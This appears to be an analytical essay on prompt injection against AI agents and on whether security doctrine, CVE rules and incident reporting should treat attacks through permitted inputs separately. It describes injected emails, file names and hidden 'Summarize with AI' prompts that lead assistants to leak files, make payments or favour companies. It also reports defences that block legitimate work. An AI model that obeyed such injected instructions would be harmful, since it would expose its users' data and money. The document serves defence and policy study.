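Bhattarai and Vu (2026) defend a similar position in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. They argue that external checks can guarantee that an agent performs no forbidden action, provided the checks work correctly and cover every action, but can't guarantee that permitted actions are harmless. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI similarly tells security teams that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorized to take.

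### Vague requests and delegated decisions

A monitor needs an exact policy, but people give inexact instructions. An employee who asks an assistant to deal with the routine messages hasn't said which messages are routine or what a reply may contain. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets the standard that rules translated from such a request should permit the same actions as the request in every situation the agent could encounter. No program can check this directly, because words such as "routine" have no fixed meaning.

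Some defences, such as Progent, have the agent's own model write the rules about which tool calls are allowed. When Xu and colleagues tested Progent, the rules let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. They also blocked legitimate actions, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. Within a model family, larger models let more attacks through, probably because they were better at following the attackers' instructions. But none of the models tested had more than 35 billion parameters, and stronger ones may write better rules. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Progent let through 0.64% of the attacks in AgentDojo, and the agent completed 87.6% of ordinary tasks.

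Labels cause the same problem as the low-water-mark rule. To be safe, software has to give a model's output the labels of every input, so the labels accumulate and the agent can soon do very little.

Hempel and colleagues tested the effect of greater caution by making KAIROS refuse every action it would normally defer. It stopped about as many attacks as before but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, half its usual share. KAIROS normally avoids spreading labels by comparing values. For example, it treats an email address as trusted if the address also appears in the user's request. This method can miss a secret that the agent has encoded or reworded. Researchers could instead estimate how much each input affected an action, for instance by removing the input and running the model again, but the extra runs would take time and money.

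Many useful tasks also require the agent to take direction from outside text, such as a client's request or a website's installation guide. Hempel and colleagues tested defences on 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers what to do as it works. They left out CaMeL because it fixes its program in advance. Progent completed 6.7% of the tasks, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent and 51.7% for KAIROS. Under attack, KAIROS completed 37.1% and the undefended agent 55.5%. KAIROS completed fewer because later steps often depended on actions that the monitor was still holding.

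*APEX* gives "execute the TODOs in this email" as an example of a request that its contracts can't fully express. A company could specify who may give instructions and for what, so that a client may ask for her own contract but not for anyone else's. The user can also tell the agent to follow a particular document, but that gives its author some of the user's authority. The adaptive attacks that still worked against KAIROS exploited tasks like this, and succeeded because the reviewing model treated the document's instructions as the user's own. A digital signature would prove who published a document, but a genuine publisher can still release hostile text, as the Amazon Q attack showed.

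Even an exact policy can permit harmful actions. If an assistant may pay only listed companies, a hostile email can't make it pay anyone else, but *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* notes that the email could still make it pay a listed company twice. CapLite has a similar gap because it restricts a message's recipients but not its content. An attacker who can influence the text could make the assistant send incorrect payment terms to the intended client.

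## The arguments for and against reorganizing AI security

A defence like CapLite limits an agent in the same way whether its orders come from a hostile email or from an intruder with a stolen password. That might suggest that it hardly matters how an attack arrives. The case for the opposite view has four premises:

1. In an important class of attacks on AI systems, the attacker exceeds no permission.
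2. Controls built against intrusion don't act on such attacks.
3. The weakness behind them can't be patched like an ordinary bug.
4. The harm they cause is large, or will be.

The conclusion is that *security doctrine* should first separate attacks through permitted inputs from attacks by unauthorized access. Security doctrine is the set of working rules organizations use to decide what counts as an attack, what to defend first and who must fix a weakness.

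Comiter comes closest to making the whole argument. He calls AI attacks "fundamentally different" from ordinary cyberattacks and writes that they require no "hacking" of the target. Lohn stresses that some of them need "little or no access to the victim's system or network", which gives the victim fewer chances to notice them. But neither claims that this division should come before every other.

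### The four premises

Comiter supplies a good objection to the first premise. Many attacks on AI are easier with a copy of the training data or details of the model, and attackers often get these by ordinary hacking. Lohn gives the example of someone who wants to fool a spy drone and breaks into the company that designed it. If most serious attacks started this way, few attackers would stay within their permissions.

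Often, though, the attacker doesn't need the stolen material. Comiter imagines a military system that identifies an enemy's aircraft from their radar signatures. Even if the training data are perfectly secure, the enemy can build a similar dataset from its own planes. Ordinary businesses also use permitted inputs to manipulate AI. Microsoft found 31 companies that had put hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button sends the user's AI assistant a prompt to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. These companies didn't have to break into anything, so the first premise is true.

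An attack is harder to recognize when it uses a permitted input. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, point out that sunglasses confuse face recognition, but people wear them for many other reasons. Comiter compares a kidnapper who wears specially designed glasses to avoid the police with a Uighur who wears them to avoid surveillance in Xinjiang. Both use a permitted input, but that doesn't show whether either person did anything wrong.

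The second premise is true of only some controls. A hostile email can pass every permission check, as in the office example. But security teams also restrict programs' privileges and log their activity, partly because some intruders will get in anyway. These measures also limit the damage from a hostile email, and they make up much of David C's advice. A supporter of the premise could correctly reply that they only help after the model has been misled, but they also only help against an intruder who has already got in. The premise therefore shows that companies can't rely on keeping people out, which designers of "zero trust" systems already assume.

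Companies do patch these flaws, which counts against the third premise. GitLab, which makes software for managing code, fixed a prompt injection flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, according to a record from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak was less straightforward. Fortune (2025) reported that the company attempted a fix in April 2025, then found further security issues in May.

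Such repairs block one route of attack through one product, but another email can still manipulate the model. Repairing the model itself is much harder. Musser and colleagues explain that it may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and that a fix for one version may not work on another trained with different data. Lohn adds that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack. Newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones, so the premise is easiest to defend if it means that nobody can yet patch the weakness with certainty.

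AI isn't the only technology with weaknesses that are hard to fix. Lohn compares them with flaws in computer hardware, which are also notoriously hard to fix. Companies work around those flaws or replace the equipment, without reorganizing their security to handle them separately.

The fourth premise is partly a forecast. In 2023, Musser and colleagues wrote that most attacks on AI had taken place in research settings, but they expected more attacks wherever attackers could gain money or a strategic advantage. Real incidents have occurred since, but the available counts still don't establish whether hostile input does more harm than break-ins. Low counts aren't very reassuring, because detecting an attack on a model can take expertise that a security team lacks, and a company may have little incentive to disclose what it finds.

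The likely harm also varies with the use. Lohn notes that few people have much reason to attack a film recommendation system, whereas military systems have determined, well-funded enemies. Comiter also worries about models that many companies share. These concerns justify extra care with particular systems, but they don't show how to sort attacks in general.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if all four premises are true, they also largely apply to dishonest employees. An accountant who sells a customer list opens only files that the company lets them open. Passwords don't stop the accountant, a software patch can't fix dishonesty, and the losses can be enormous. This is a good reason to have a program for insider threats, but not to start every security decision by asking whether the attacker is an employee.

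The argument needs a fifth premise, that first dividing attacks into those that use permitted inputs and those that use unauthorized access helps with more decisions than starting with any other division. Neither Comiter nor Lohn defends that claim, and their recommendations don't depend on it.

Comiter proposes "AI Security Compliance" programs, modelled on the security rules for businesses that handle card payments. Regulators would require them for government and high-risk uses of AI, and make them optional elsewhere. Before adopting an AI system, an organization would carry out a "suitability test" covering the system's value, how easy it is to attack, the damage an attack could do, what the organization would lose by going without it, and the alternatives.

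Comiter applies this test to a social network's filter for extremist posts. The filter is vulnerable, but a successful attack leaves the network no worse off than it would be without a filter, and people couldn't check so many posts by hand. AI is therefore suitable if staff occasionally audit the results. The test is sensible, and it works equally well if the attacker has stolen the model.

Musser and colleagues started from similar facts but recommended extending existing procedures instead of creating separate ones for AI. Their report came from a workshop that Georgetown and Stanford held in July 2022, with Lohn among the organizers. The participants agreed that flaws in AI differ from ordinary software flaws, but didn't think the differences were large enough to justify new processes. They also saw no need to amend anti-hacking law, since a new offence of "AI hacking" could easily be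 too broad and other laws probably cover malicious attacks already.

In a post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Security Risks of AI* (2023), James Dempsey, another workshop organizer, wrote that the starting point is "to assume that AI security is a subset of cybersecurity". He opposed "siloing" AI security in a separate policy area. But the workshop report warns against handing the work to existing security teams without more training and resources. It recommends consulting people who study bias in AI, because poor data and design choices can cause both biased decisions and security failures.

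The workshop took place before AI agents were in wide use, so its participants weren't judging systems like the office assistant. This makes their confidence in existing procedures less persuasive today, although those procedures have since worked for some cases of prompt injection.

### Official guidance

Official bodies have mostly extended existing practice too. In a post for the NCSC, David C recommends mostly familiar remedies and aligns them with TS 104 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI. Its 13 principles set baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to disposal. David C does warn that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is "dangerous", which sounds like support for reorganizing. The post also tells security teams to beware of vendors who claim their products "stop" prompt injection.

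In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies published advice on protecting AI data from poisoning and other risks. That August, NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to several uses of AI, including agents. CISA sponsors the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives publicly disclosed security flaws standard identifiers. At a conference in April 2026, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said AI companies "should be better represented" in the program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

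None of these bodies divides AI security first by whether an attack uses permitted inputs or unauthorized access. Their agreement is only modest evidence against doing so, because an agency that already maintains a catalogue of controls has an obvious reason to add to it rather than start again.

### Other ways to divide attacks first

An organization could instead start with the authority an attack uses, the security property it violates, or the attacker's capabilities. The table shows how each approach would treat a stranger's email that gets the office assistant to send out a confidential contract.

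| First division | What to ask about the email | An attack in the same group | An attack in a different group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Did the sender have to break in? | A stranger's false invoice | The same email from a stolen mailbox |
| Authority | What can the assistant do after reading it? | An intruder giving orders to the same assistant | The same email to an assistant that can only write summaries |
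| Property | What did the company lose? | Theft of the contract from a server | An email that makes the assistant delete the contract |
| Capability | What could the attacker change or observe? | The same email from a stolen mailbox | Repeated questions from a customer |

The security writer Bruce Schneier defends a version of the third approach, with integrity as the main goal. Schneier on Security's *The Age of Integrity* classifies both stickers on road signs and prompt injection as integrity attacks, because in each case the model can't distinguish legitimate data from malicious input. Integrity here means that data are correct from collection through every later use. Honest mistakes therefore count as integrity failures, as does a system's inability to guarantee that its data are accurate, even when nobody has tampered with them. At a security conference in March 2026, Schneier said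 that people in the field had neglected integrity for far too long, as SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reported.

This approach covers false invoices and poisoned training data, which a company could overlook if it thought only about hostile instructions. But it also covers an intruder who changes balances in a bank's database, one of Schneier's examples. The bank can't decide whether to replace its passwords or restrict its AI assistant just from knowing that an attack violated integrity. Schneier's list of unsolved research problems includes how to measure integrity and how to recover from a breach of it.

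Authority is the most useful place to start when designing an agent. David C suggests estimating the harm from prompt injection by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. A company can make that estimate without predicting how the attacker will get in. This approach works less well when the harm comes from what the model tells people. An assistant that has learned to favour one company might give biased advice about health or money, and taking away its tools wouldn't prevent that.

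### CVE numbers and bounties

A CVE number identifies a flaw so that everyone discussing or repairing it knows they mean the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, define a vulnerability partly as a condition that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", which doesn't require a break-in. Musser and colleagues used the same wording in 2023, which helps explain why they thought existing procedures could cover AI.

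The rules for assigning CVE numbers forbid deciding solely on the type of technology, so a company can't refuse a number just because the flaw involves AI. They also recommend assigning numbers whether or not a fix exists, so the third premise, that the weakness can't be patched, is no reason to deny a number to a prompt injection flaw.

A flaw that lets a stranger's email extract a confidential contract would qualify under the rules. A new wording that gets past a filter normally wouldn't, because the rules exclude ways around "inherently imperfect detection". Stickers on a stop sign are harder to classify. Physical attacks generally don't count unless the product has a feature, claim or policy that defends against them. But the examples in the rules involve acts such as tampering with hardware, so the drafters may not have been thinking of road signs.

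The product's maker usually gets the first chance to decide whether an attack counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to its severity ratings that August. One of them, "inference manipulation", covers attacks that change a model's response without changing the model. In late 2024, Microsoft listed this category in its bounty program for Copilot, with general awards of $4,000 to $30,000. EchoLeak and the GitLab flaw both received CVE numbers. A researcher had reported the GitLab flaw through GitLab's bounty program.

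Vendors also rejected some reports. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes how a file name could carry a prompt injection into GitHub's Copilot Chat. According to Tenable, the vendor replied that this wasn't a security issue because Workspace Trust, which asks users whether they trust the files in a project, should mitigate it. Relying on Workspace Trust raises the same problem as approving an MCP server, since a user who trusts a project hasn't necessarily agreed to let Copilot follow instructions in its file names.

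Microsoft also closed four reports about Copilot from the engineer John Russell, including a leak of its hidden instructions and a way to run commands inside its *sandbox*, an isolated space for running code. According to HackingPassion, Microsoft replied that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". EchoLeak received a CVE number even though the attacker was permitted to send the input. It let an outsider take somebody else's data, whereas leaking hidden instructions or running commands in a sandbox doesn't obviously harm another user. If that is why Microsoft treated them differently, its decisions depended on the attack's effect.

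If a flaw is already public and the maker declines to assign a CVE number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a more senior organization in the CVE program has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. Anyone who still can't decide after a reasonable effort should lean towards assigning a number.

StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* objects to using CVE numbers for AI because the CVE system is already noisy and AI doesn't behave the same way every time. Noise would be a serious problem if every successful prompt got its own number. But the rules assign separate numbers only to flaws that can be fixed independently, so a thousand wordings that exploit one weakness should share a number. Unpredictable behaviour makes it harder to confirm a report or a repair, but testers can deal with that by repeating their tests.

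### Who has to fix the weakness

When a product is built on another company's language model, it can be unclear which company is responsible for a vulnerability. Under the CVE rules for products that depend on one another, if there is a secure way to use the underlying product, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number. Otherwise, the underlying product gets a single number.

Whether prompt injection is a flaw in the model or in the application depends on whether a developer can build a secure application on a model that may obey hostile text. Defences that keep such a model away from dangerous actions suggest that developers can do this for some tasks, in which case each developer has to fix its own application. An assistant that must read and act on email from strangers is harder to secure, so there is a stronger case that the flaw is in the model.

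NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and the software frameworks around models, not to models themselves. It considers a model's susceptibility to adversarial inputs a statistical property that application designers have to allow for. NVIDIA also releases models, so it would benefit from that arrangement. But a working group of the CVE program also emphasized that most problems arise in applications, according to October minutes from the CVE Board (2025). The group was drafting guidance on when prompt injection should get a CVE number.

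The rules on default settings help divide responsibility between the application's maker and its customer. An office assistant might, by default, read mail from strangers, open private files and send messages without approval. If these defaults allow an attack as soon as someone installs the assistant, they should normally count as a vulnerability. The maker's product normally isn't vulnerable if it comes with safe settings and the customer knowingly turns on a well-documented option that removes them.

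None of this depends on whether the attacker had permission to write. Permission does matter for warning a supplier whose mailbox an attacker has used, and a company that starts from authority might overlook that step.

### What to test before release

A team that tests only for break-ins could approve an assistant that obeys hostile instructions in an email. Treating attacks through permitted inputs and attacks by unauthorized access as separate categories prevents this mistake, because testers then have to list everything the assistant reads and who can write it. The list should include emails, file names, tool descriptions and links that carry prompts.

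To decide how hard to attack each channel, testers need to know the attacker's capabilities as well as the list. A fixed set of prompts would be too easy a test for a channel where customers can see each reply and try again. How much failure the company can accept depends on the system's authority. An occasional mistake may be tolerable in an assistant that only drafts replies, but not in one that makes payments.

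Some of this work has to happen long before release. Musser and colleagues explain that many machine-learning tools default to image-processing methods that are vulnerable to evasion attacks. Switching to a safer method after training can require substantial retraining, because the model has learned from images processed the old way. A developer who checks for this vulnerability only after finishing the product may therefore find it too expensive to fix.

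### What to report as an incident

If a stranger's email gets an AI assistant to send out a file of customers' personal details, the customers have lost their privacy whether or not anyone broke in. Under EU data protection law, a personal data breach includes a breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure. It would be a weak excuse for a company to say that its security was never breached because every permission check passed. The US definition of an incident for federal agencies is also broad enough to include such a case.

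Requiring organizations to report only intrusions would miss attacks through permitted inputs. But requiring them to report every hostile input would produce far too many reports, since an assistant may receive hostile emails every day and ignore them all. It makes more sense to require a report when an attack has an effect, such as a disclosure, a payment or a deleted file, and to include unsuccessful attempts only when they reveal a serious weakness that others share.

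Musser and colleagues found that organizations rarely shared what they learned about attacks on AI, and recommended trusted arrangements for doing so. After an incident, other companies that use the same AI assistant need to know whether to restrict it, replace stolen passwords, or do both. A report that mentions only "unauthorized access" could lead them to look for an intruder while their own assistants keep following instructions in the same malicious email.
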